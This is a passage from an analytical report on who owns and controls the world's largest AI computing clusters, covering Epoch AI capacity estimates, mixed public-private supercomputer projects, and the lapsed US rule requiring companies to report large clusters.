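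Abilene is a better test because Oracle disclosed the site's capacity after Epoch AI had estimated it. Epoch AI had expected the finished site to need 843 MW. In September, Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings had 618 MW, which implies 824 MW for all eight, so the estimate was only 2 percent too high. The timing was less accurate. Oracle had delivered the fifth and sixth buildings by 10 September, but the dataset did not include them until 28 October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The current total includes the last two buildings because, judging by how long an earlier one took, they should have been ready by November.

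#### Where the method fails

New Carlisle has no outdoor cooling units to count, because Amazon cools the halls directly with outside air. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* mostly estimates when each building started operating by assuming that this happens about five months after the roof is complete. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings Epoch AI had counted as operational.

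Epoch AI's first dates for Meta's Prometheus site were badly wrong. Its June chart put the site at 760,000 H100-equivalents on 28 May and ranked it the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for that date, and on the revised figures Meta never held first place. The correction is based partly on infrared drone video from 31 August, which showed hot roof vents on four tents in a group of six. About 69 percent of the capacity of the gas plant next door was running, close to the two-thirds expected if four of the six tents were in use.

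Even the 770,000 in the table is a projection that assumes two gas plants were fully running by 30 November, as planning documents had indicated. The last figure based on direct observation is 536,000, from the end of August.

A site's chip type is harder to determine than its power, because it can't be seen from above. Epoch AI often infers it from what the owner was buying at the time. On 6 November it cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising its view of which chips were there, though its power estimate hardly changed.

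Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Colossus 2 leads Abilene by a factor of 1.45 in computing power and New Carlisle by a factor of only 1.2 in electrical power, so the order of the sites could be wrong. An error of this size would make little difference to the comparison with El Capitan.

Power contracts could settle some of these doubts, but outsiders rarely see the details. On 29 November Musk wrote that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, would give Colossus 2 almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the authority had not stated the amount or the date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Official details were also scant for the large battery at SpaceXAI's Memphis complex, and Canary Media's *xAI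 has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* relied on a satellite image that showed 720 battery units.

### The companies' share of all AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips sold, whereas Pilz and colleagues had counted supercomputers. It divides the world's leading AI chips among the large American technology and cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers. The estimates start from chipmakers' revenue, so they include chips at sites that nobody has reported. But they may also include chips that are not yet running, because a chipmaker may record a sale weeks or months before the chip is in use.

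The four largest owners of computing power at the end of 2025 were all companies, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, and the others were Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Epoch AI does not divide the total into public and private, however. Many public owners presumably fall under "Other", and the Chinese category does not separate state-owned companies from the rest. The latest published private share is still the 80 percent for 2025.

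The data-centre list covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It can't be used to calculate a newer share because it generally includes only sites planned to reach about 100 MW, and even El Capitan is too small for that.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Governments and universities owned 15 percent of the computing power in the 2025 dataset. To own the same share of the world's stock, they would have needed, by a rough estimate, about 50 machines the size of El Capitan.

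In March 2025, the public machines in the 2025 dataset had the computing power of about 190,000 H100s. If that total kept growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, it reached about 300,000 by January 2026, or 2 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the dataset missed half of public computing power, the share would be 4 percent. Companies therefore probably owned at least 95 percent of AI computing power at the start of 2026. The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption about how much public computing power the dataset missed, particularly in China.

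### Spending in 2026

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). These budgets also cover things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. At Epoch AI's rate per megawatt, Microsoft's budget alone would pay for about seven sites like the one in Atlanta. The $600 million that El Capitan reportedly cost would pay for about 16 MW, or 2 percent of the Abilene site.

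SpaceX plans to grow even faster. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, count 3.6 gigawatts under construction at its sites and report that the company aims for about 13 gigawatts in 2027. They think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. For comparison, the 99 data centres on Epoch AI's list have a total of 15.7 gigawatts for computing.

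Plans this large often slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site would start in March 2026 and the whole site would be finished by September 2027. The first phase started about a month late, by Epoch AI's dating, and the expected completion has moved to the second quarter of 2028. The finished site should need 2,263 MW for computing, nearly twice what Colossus 2 has now. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 MW in early 2028 for a Louisiana site still under construction.

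### Who controls the chips at Abilene

At Stargate Abilene, one company built the campus, another owns the chips and a third uses them. Crusoe, which develops AI data centres, built the campus. TensorFeed lists Oracle as the main tenant. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle also owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The site is named after Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres.

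Crusoe decides who gets the next buildings, and Epoch AI expects Microsoft to own and use the chips in an expansion of the campus from 2027. Oracle buys and installs the chips that OpenAI uses, and will keep them if OpenAI leaves. While the contract lasts, OpenAI decides which models to train on them. A list of owners would credit the whole site to Oracle, even though Oracle is the company least likely to choose what the chips compute.

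Crusoe reported the power of each building at Abilene, Oracle told investors how many buildings it had delivered, and a Texas filing gave a completion date for some of the halls. From this information, Epoch AI could work out the size of the site to within a few percent, but none of it shows what OpenAI is training there.

Counting by owner also splits up the computing power that one AI developer can use. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, either Oracle or the Japanese investment company SoftBank will own the hardware at each planned Stargate site in the United States, but all the sites will serve OpenAI. OpenAI probably also uses Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin.

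Anthropic is an even clearer example, because it would not appear in a ranking of the five sites' owners. It uses Amazon's New Carlisle site and, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, has had a contract for all of the first Colossus since May 2026. Together these have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Abilene. Anthropic also uses part of Colossus 2.

xAI had built the first Colossus to compete with companies such as Anthropic. Now Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, Morningstar reports. xAI announced that Anthropic would use the first Colossus to serve paying subscribers to its Claude models. SpaceX, as the owner, has some power over a competitor, since it could decline to renew the contract. It also has a strong financial reason to keep the chips running for that competitor.

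Even the listed owner can be uncertain. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and warns that developers or outside investors may co-own some of the hardware through joint ventures. Chips can also serve as security for loans, which could give lenders a claim on them if the owner defaulted. Epoch AI projects more than 2 million H100-equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that the data-centre company QTS is developing. It named no chip owner for the site in its June chart, then listed Meta in October with the note "speculative".

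## Machines with both public and private owners

Machines with both public and private owners made up only about 5 percent of the total performance in the 2025 dataset. That year, the United States, the European Union and two Gulf states announced AI projects far larger than anything governments had built, and most of them combine public and private money. If governments ended up owning enough of that computing power, it could undo part of the shift toward companies.

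The dataset counts a private project as mixed if a government supplies more than 25 percent of its funding. It has no matching threshold for company funding of public machines, so a government laboratory could get half the price of a computer from a chipmaker, and the computer would still count as public. In the projects below, different parties often provide the money, own the hardware and decide how it is used.

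### Solstice

On 28 October 2025 the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. NVIDIA and Oracle were to build it with Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. A 10,000-chip machine, Equinox, would come first, in 2026, and Oracle would meanwhile let the department's researchers use its own computers. The department promised "shared investments and shared computing power" in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), but gave no cost for either machine and no date for Solstice.

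A Blackwell chip has about 2.3 to 2.5 times the 16-bit performance of an H100, depending on the version, so Solstice would come to roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than five times El Capitan, slightly more than the first Colossus had in February 2025, and about a sixth of what Colossus 2 had in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* gives a 4-bit figure of 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). That works out at 20 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, which NVIDIA's chips reach only with the sparsity shortcut. At 16 bits and without the shortcut, the two machines would have about an eighth of that performance.

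According to Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer*, the partnership would include "industry investments and use cases", which suggests that companies would pay for part of Solstice and run their own work on it. Lockwood found it unclear who was paying, where the machine would be and what research it was for. He thought Oracle might install Equinox as a "dedicated region", a piece of its cloud inside a customer's building. The cloud company normally still owns the hardware in such a region, so a computer in a federal laboratory could count as privately owned.

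Nine months later, Argonne was still looking for funding. On 21 July 2026 it asked companies and universities how they might help build, finance and use a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation. The Genesis Mission is the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI, which President Trump began by executive order in November 2025. The center would have 100,000 GPUs on Argonne's land, with NVIDIA as "anchor partner" (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The site, supplier and number of chips all match Solstice, so this is probably the same project under a new name. Argonne also wanted one or more companies to handle the integration or infrastructure, which had seemed to be Oracle's job in 2025.

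Argonne hopes to avoid using much taxpayer money. It estimates that the first phase will need at least $6 billion of private investment in 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). That may be close to the full cost of Solstice, which Tom's Hardware puts at 200 MW. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 million per megawatt of computing, Solstice would cost $7.6 billion if all 200 MW went to the computers, or about $5.4 billion if the 200 MW includes a generous allowance for cooling.

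With $6 billion from private investors, the government would have to add more than $2 billion to pass the 25 percent threshold. That would be a large part of the federal commitments to the entire Genesis Mission, which has 278 research projects to support and which Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts at just over $5 billion. Unless the department takes ownership of some of the chips, the largest AI supercomputer on any of its sites could therefore be listed in the dataset as private. The government would also contribute the land, but the rule doesn't specify whether land counts as funding.

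Argonne also had not settled who would decide what the chips run. It asked for ideas on governance, access and how to divide up the time, and invited organisations to reserve capacity in advance. These terms could matter more than whether the machine is labelled public or private. A government that owned none of the chips but had a contract for half the hours would have more computing power for its researchers than it gets from El Capitan.

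Progress on the hardware has also been slow. In 2025 the department said that construction for Equinox would begin immediately, and *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) reported that the machine was due in the first half of 2026. But Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines as "in the planning stages". AMD expected its machine at Oak Ridge to be the first in operation for the Genesis Mission, in October 2026, which suggests that Equinox had missed its date.

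### Lux

The terms for AMD's machine, Lux, are much clearer. Lux is one of two computers in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Energy Department, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). It entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November 2026. The other computer, Discovery, will follow later.

AMD and the department are both investing in Lux, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory operates for the department. The laboratory does not disclose how AMD and the department split the cost. Lockwood understands that AMD will buy time on Lux at a price that covers the laboratory's costs. If so, AMD is closer to a large customer than to a part owner, and Lux is best classed as public. If AMD owns some of the chips, Lux is mixed. The 25 percent rule does not help classify Lux, because it applies only to private projects.

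Oak Ridge offers 3.5 million server-hours a year on Lux, equal to running 400 of its more than 500 eight-chip servers around the clock. Half of this time goes to the Genesis Mission, and the other half is for paying users. AMD will use some of the paying users' half for development and testing and offer some to other partners, which may be companies or public bodies. The smallest purchase is 175,000 server-hours over six months, enough to keep 320 chips busy throughout.

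The government therefore sets the purpose of only half the work on a machine in its own laboratory. But it knows far more about the other half than it would if that work ran in a company's data centre, because Oak Ridge approves the customers, schedules their jobs and can see how many chips each job uses. Outsiders know much less. For example, Arena Physica plans to use Lux to train its next model for predicting electromagnetic fields, but it has not disclosed when training will start or how much time it will get on the machine, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026).

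Private partners seem to have made the purchase faster. The Department of Energy (2025) announced Lux on 27 October 2025 and promised to have it in place in early 2026. The first funded projects were not due to start until October 2026, so the machine was probably late, but a year is still much shorter than the four and a half years for Summit or the six for El Capitan. Lux was faster partly because AMD was already making the chips. The partnership also changed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) described a role for Oracle's cloud in Lux, but Lockwood noticed that all mentions of Oracle had disappeared by about early 2026.

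Lux is small by the standards of 2026. Its roughly 4,000 chips can together perform 2 × 10^19 8-bit operations per second, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s and less than a quarter of El Capitan's total. By November, with Colossus 2 as the leader, the dataset's 1 percent threshold had risen to almost 15,000 H100-equivalents, so Lux would not have qualified.

### JUPITER and the European gigafactories

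Europe has both a plainly public machine and plans for much larger mixed ones. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 23,500 GH200 chips. A GH200 combines a main processor with a GPU as fast as an H100, so JUPITER's 16-bit performance is

23,500 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s,

which puts it between Frontier and El Capitan. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, paid half of the roughly 500 million euros for the machine and its operation. The German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter. Researchers apply for time, and public bodies decide who gets it. Companies supplied the equipment, and start-ups can apply to use it, but no company has an owner's say.

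EuroHPC is buying its next large AI machine, LUMI-AI, in the same way. The French government had recently renationalised Bull, the supercomputer maker that won the order, so the machine will have a public buyer and a state-owned builder (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Its AI chips will still come from AMD, and it is planned to start operating in 2027 (Rißka, *LUMI AI Factory*). Public ownership gives European governments control over how the machine is used, but they still depend on American companies for its successor.

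The planned AI gigafactories follow a different model, in which the European Union would pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing hardware, the host countries would pay at least as much, and private investors would supply the rest. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a 20-billion-euro fund to help build four gigafactories, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. Each would have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. By June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites.

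A gigafactory would count as mixed if its two public funders each paid 17 percent, for a total of 34 percent. Lowering each contribution to 12 percent would make it count as private, though little else would be different. On EuroHPC's existing machines, the Union receives computing time in proportion to its share of the cost. Under the same rule, public funders with a 34 percent share of a gigafactory would receive the equivalent of 34,000 H100s, about one and a half times the capacity of JUPITER. But the dataset would count the entire machine as mixed, including the two-thirds that investors could use or rent out as they liked.

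The European Union had to change EuroHPC's founding law before it could fund these projects, and did so only in January 2026. That June, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimated in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together had less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Five gigafactories of the minimum size would add 500,000 H100-equivalents, well short of the 818,000 that New Carlisle had by November.

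### Stargate UAE and Humain

Gulf governments take part mainly through companies. Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first large part of a campus meant to reach 5 gigawatts. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is to build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and the company's shareholders include an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund and Microsoft.

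Epoch AI classes Stargate UAE as mixed but lists "Stargate (OpenAI)" as the owner and OpenAI as the user. It names no owner for the 5-gigawatt campus and calls its performance estimate "very rough". The mixed label therefore reflects the state's part in the project rather than an established division of chip ownership. If G42 ends up owning the hardware and OpenAI using it, the Emirati state would have a stake in a computer while an American company decided what to run on it. The state could still refuse to extend the contract or the site, but the United States would also have a say because the chips need an American export licence.

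Saudi Arabia's Humain is more simply a state company. The crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched it in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. It plans to build up to 500 MW of data centres over five years, with several hundred thousand NVIDIA chips. The first phase, with 18,000 of NVIDIA's GB300s, would match about 45,000 H100s in computing power, roughly the same as El Capitan.

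Epoch AI classes Humain's project as mixed. One could equally call it public, since its owner is a sovereign wealth fund, or private, since Humain is legally a company. Such projects are hard to classify consistently. DataVolt, another Saudi company, plans a 1.5-gigawatt campus under an agreement with Neom, a development owned by the same fund, and Epoch AI lists that campus as private.

Humain also intends to rent computing power to foreign AI companies. In November 2025 it announced plans with xAI for a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia. Projects like this could bring the Saudi state income and some influence over an AI developer that depends on its chips. Owning the chips would not let Saudi officials see what the developer trained on them, unless the contract required disclosure.

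A project can also receive state money and still be labelled private. When OpenAI announced the American Stargate programme in January 2025, one of its four initial investors was MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. The partners did not disclose MGX's share, and Epoch AI lists the site at Abilene, Texas, as private. But it lists a planned 1-gigawatt campus in France as mixed, without naming an owner. France and the United Arab Emirates are to invest in the campus, and the French start-up Mistral is expected to use it. The "mixed" label therefore covers investment from both host and foreign governments, although only the host government can also pass laws that bind the site.

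Companies have a practical reason to accept governments as partners, since governments can help them build data centres sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that speed mattered most. A one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American price for electricity to start a year sooner. Governments can offer land, permits and power connections much more easily than they can outbid Microsoft for chips. The United Arab Emirates and the United States ranked highest in the model largely because projects there moved fastest, though a war that delayed projects in the Emirates by a year and a half would drop the country to fourth.

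### Chinese state companies and local governments

China has had machines of this kind for longer, but they are harder to identify because the public version of the dataset leaves out the names of Chinese entries. Other public information reveals a few, including a computing centre that China Mobile, a telephone company controlled by the central government, opened in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, in 2024. China Mobile reported that the centre had about 20,000 AI chips, most of them Chinese, and a performance of 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is about 6,800 H100-equivalents, or a third of an H100 per chip.

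The dataset counts China Mobile's Hohhot centre as private, but the Chinese leadership appoints the company's heads and can tell it what to build. The Chinese government can probably monitor and influence the centre about as much as the US government can El Capitan. China Telecom, another state company, has used its own cluster in Shanghai to train large language models on Chinese chips, so a state-controlled company both owned the hardware and decided how to use it.

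Local governments have built machines that companies help to run or use. The city of Wuhan opened an AI computing centre in 2021 with chips from Huawei, a private Chinese technology company, and rented out time to local universities and businesses. The centre started with about 10^17 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100 H100s. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, had a larger, government-funded machine with 4,096 Huawei chips. In 2021, researchers from Huawei and the laboratory used half of those chips to train PanGu-α, one of the largest Chinese language models of its time, which gave Huawei experience with a very large training run.

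The public data don't show how many Chinese machines are mislabeled, but correcting the labels could change the global shares by at most 15 percentage points. Pilz and colleagues put China at 15 percent of the performance in the dataset in 2025. Even if they had classed every Chinese machine as private and the state controlled all of them, moving them to the public side would cut the companies' share from 80 to 65 percent, still a clear majority. The true effect must be smaller, because some Chinese machines already count as public and firms such as Alibaba own others.

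### What public machines are for now

In 2019, public machines were among the best places in the world to train a large model. They are now useful for AI mainly because they provide computing time to researchers who cannot afford to rent thousands of chips.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that academic teams produced about 65 percent of large machine-learning models in 2012 but only about 10 percent in 2023. They warned that universities would also be less able to examine and criticise the models companies built, and proposed publicly funded computing for research on safety, security and how models work internally.

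Newer figures suggest the gap has widened. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 to industry, up from 60 percent the year before. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because a model can be notable without being large. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower.

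The Genesis Mission gets half of the time on Lux, a new public machine. Its share comes to 14 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 4,000 H100s running continuously. If all 278 of the programme's projects shared this time equally, each would get the equivalent of 15 H100s, enough to adapt an existing model or train a fairly small one.

Alternatively, Oak Ridge could give one team the whole machine for two weeks. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, that would provide

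10^19 × 0.4 × 14 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations,

or a little over a fifth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2022. Very few university groups could rent that much. But each such run would take almost a tenth of the time available to the programme for the year, so Oak Ridge could support only about ten, with nothing left for anyone else.

Solstice would allow much more. Argonne has asked how a consortium of universities and medical centres might get researchers computing power that their institutions could not obtain alone. But private investors putting in $6 billion will want something in return, and the most obvious thing to offer them is time on the machine. The less the government pays, the less time it can probably reserve for users who don't pay.

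Some public programmes now provide access to company hardware instead. Microsoft promised the Genesis Mission $40 million of cloud and AI credits over three years, Burt reports. If researchers spent all of it on computing, at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, they could run about 600 H100s continuously for the three years, or about four for each of the 142 universities in the programme's consortium. Burt calls Microsoft's contribution a drop in the bucket. Credits can be available much sooner than a new supercomputer, but Microsoft keeps the chips, and researchers' continued access depends on Microsoft renewing the offer.

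### Whether these projects reverse the crossover

The table compares the main projects with Colossus 2, which had 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026. Epoch AI estimated the Gulf figures from the planned power supply and completion date.

| Project | Status | H100-equivalents | Size relative to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile's Hohhot centre | opened in 2024 | 6,800 | 0.5% |
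| Lux | in the TOP500 since November 2026 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| JUPITER | opened in 2025 | 23,500 | 1.6% |
| One European gigafactory | planned | at least 100,000 | 7% |
| Solstice | planned, no date | about 240,000 | 16% |
| Humain, 500 MW | planned for 2030 | 1.5 million | 100% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | planned for about 2029 | 2.5 million | 170% |

The American and European plans are too small to reverse the companies' majority. If Solstice, Equinox and five gigafactories had all been running in January 2026, and governments had owned every chip in them, they would have added about 770,000 H100-equivalents to a world stock of about 15 million. The companies' share would have fallen from about 95 percent to about 90 percent. Private investors would actually own much of this hardware, and the companies' stock will be far larger by the time any of it runs.

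The Gulf projects are large enough to matter, but they are years away. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would have 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than the whole world had at the start of 2026. If the world's stock only doubled every year, it would reach 240 million by January 2030, and the campus would make up about 8 percent of it. American companies would use most of the campus's computing power.

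Private ownership of the largest machine is less secure. If Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, were running today at its planned size, it would be the largest AI supercomputer in the world, and it would have both public and private owners. To take first place when it is built, it would have to be finished on time, and private companies would have to slow their own construction a great deal. SpaceX alone aims for about 13 gigawatts in 2027, two years before Stargate UAE is due to reach 1 gigawatt.

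The new projects combine public and private ownership without moving much computing power back to governments. They differ in how much oversight they give the governments involved. The Energy Department can see and schedule every job on Lux, although AMD helped pay for it. The Emirati government could finance a cluster many times larger and know little about what OpenAI trains there.

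## The US rule on reporting large clusters

The US government can see what runs on Lux, but it has to ask companies about the clusters in their data centres. President Joe Biden tried to make companies report these clusters with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the rule took effect.

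### What owners had to report

The order required any company, person or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if all its machines were in a single data centre, a network of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, and its theoretical peak reached 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

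The order had separate rules for how companies used their clusters. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report on the training, how it protected the model from theft, and its safety tests. Companies did not have to report using a cluster to answer customers' questions.

The department had 90 days to start collecting this information. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about the industries that national defence depends on. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, described the new duty as one to report safety tests, and BIS did send the survey to companies it had identified as building or planning large models. It may therefore have missed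 cloud companies that only rented out their chips.

The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have replaced this single survey with regular reports and changed the definition of a cluster.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Network speed | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
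| Location | a single data centre | no condition |
| Frequency | not specified for clusters | every quarter |
| Plans | not specified for clusters | the next six months |

Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS a notice of any cluster above the threshold that it was acquiring or building, or planned to acquire or build within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. After last reporting a cluster, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The rule also covered American companies' foreign branches, and its definition of a company included universities.

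If the rule had been in force in 2024 and Colossus had counted as above the threshold, the six-month horizon would have required xAI to include it in its notice of 15 July, giving the government about seven weeks' warning before the first part started.

The proposal defines clusters but contains little else about them. It lists the topics that BIS's questions had to cover, including training plans, the security of models and the results of safety tests. The list omits the location and computing power of clusters, which appear only in the introduction, where the proposal repeats the order. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was a minimum.

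### Which clusters the threshold caught

An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a cluster needed

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

to reach the threshold. At 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast, about 50,500 were enough. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not make clear which number format the government had in mind. The table shows each machine's performance as a multiple of the threshold.

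| Machine | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Each of Meta's clusters, March 2024 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| El Capitan | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Tesla's 50,000 H100s in Texas | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Colossus, September 2024 (100,000 H100s) | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Colossus, February 2025 | 1.98 | 3.96 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 15 | 29 |

When Biden signed the order, no known machine was near the threshold, which was about seven times Frontier's performance. Ten months later, the first part of Colossus was about 1,100 chips short of the threshold at 16-bit precision, but it had almost twice the required performance at 8-bit precision.

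Microsoft and Meta also had sites of about 100,000 H100s by late 2024. At least three US clusters were reportable if 8-bit operations counted, but if only 16-bit operations did, possibly none was until xAI doubled Colossus that winter. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The range is wide given that BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though it may have kept the estimate vague to protect the companies' answers.

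The wording partly supports the 8-bit reading. It refers to "integer or floating-point operations" and to a theoretical maximum. Companies rarely train large models with integers, so the drafters probably wanted to count a chip's highest speed. But they also wrote "for training AI", and in 2023 most developers still trained at 16 bits.

The order also did not say whether to use the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some zeros, or whether multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as one operation or two. Each choice could change the result by a factor of two. Depending on the answers, the threshold could have been anywhere from about 25,000 to 202,000 H100s. The proposed rule excluded sparsity and counted the combined step as two operations, as chipmakers do. That narrowed the range to between 50,500 and 101,000, but BIS still did not name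 a number format. The omission has become more important because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also have a fast 4-bit mode. If 4-bit operations counted as training, about 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold.

The cluster threshold was also high compared with the one for models. At 40 percent of its peak, a cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds,

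or 29 days. Either of Meta's 2024 clusters could have done the same work in about four months. The government would have heard about the model, but Meta would not have had to report the cluster.

### Splitting clusters and improving chips

Suppose a company has 120,000 H100s. At a single site, they exceed the threshold in both formats. If the company splits them equally between two sites, each site has 0.59 times the threshold at 16 bits and 1.19 times at 8 bits, so the company may or may not have to report. If it splits them equally among four, no site reaches the threshold in either format and the company has nothing to report, even if it trains one model on all 120,000 chips.

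Few companies would build four data centres just to avoid a reporting requirement, but they have other reasons to spread out their computing. Pilz and colleagues expect shortages of electrical power to push companies toward training across several sites, and suggest that a company's total computing power may then become a better measure than its largest machine. The order's definition would have missed more and more of this computing power even if no company had tried to evade it.

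The proposed rule closed this gap by dropping the requirement of a single data centre, but this created another problem. Machines count as one cluster if they are "transitively connected", so A and C belong together if both have a fast connection to B. Large cloud companies link their data centres with fibre that carries far more than 300 gigabits per second. Read literally, the rule might therefore treat all of a company's AI chips in the country as a single cluster. It specifies "data center networking", which may exclude long-distance fibre, but it doesn't define the term. A report on one nationwide cluster would be useful for measuring a company's total, but much less useful for locating its chips.

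*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a large cluster as the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, even if they are spread over many locations, so the definition does not depend on how the chips are connected. It would include far more owners than the American threshold did.

The networking condition also limited the rule to clusters suited to training. A company can run finished models on many small groups of chips with slow connections between them, and such a site would not count at any size. The increase from 100 to 300 gigabits per second probably made little difference to training clusters. NVIDIA's usual network for H100s gives each chip a 400-gigabit connection, and a cluster of older A100s would have needed about 320,000 chips to reach the computing threshold at 16-bit precision.

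Chip improvements counteract splitting by bringing more clusters above a fixed threshold. Reaching 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits would have taken 800,000 of the V100 chips used in Summit, but takes only 40,000 to 44,000 Blackwell chips. The eight buildings at Oracle's Abilene site average about 127,000 H100-equivalents each, so a single building would now be reportable at either 16 or 8 bits. To keep every part of Colossus 2 below the threshold, SpaceXAI would have to divide it among 15 sites if its speed were measured at 16 bits, or 30 at 8 bits.

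Whether the threshold should rise depends on the purpose of the reports. A government would have to raise it every year or so to track only the few most powerful machines, but would do better to keep it fixed if it wants to know how much computing power the country has, since the reports would then cover a growing share of the total. The order told the Commerce Department to update the definition regularly, and BIS expected that this might limit the number of companies that had to report.

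### How the rule ended

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposal. The department did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, as he confirmed in a letter to Congress (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

Three days later he signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any measure the advisers found to be an obstacle to American dominance in AI, and to grant all available exemptions in the meantime.

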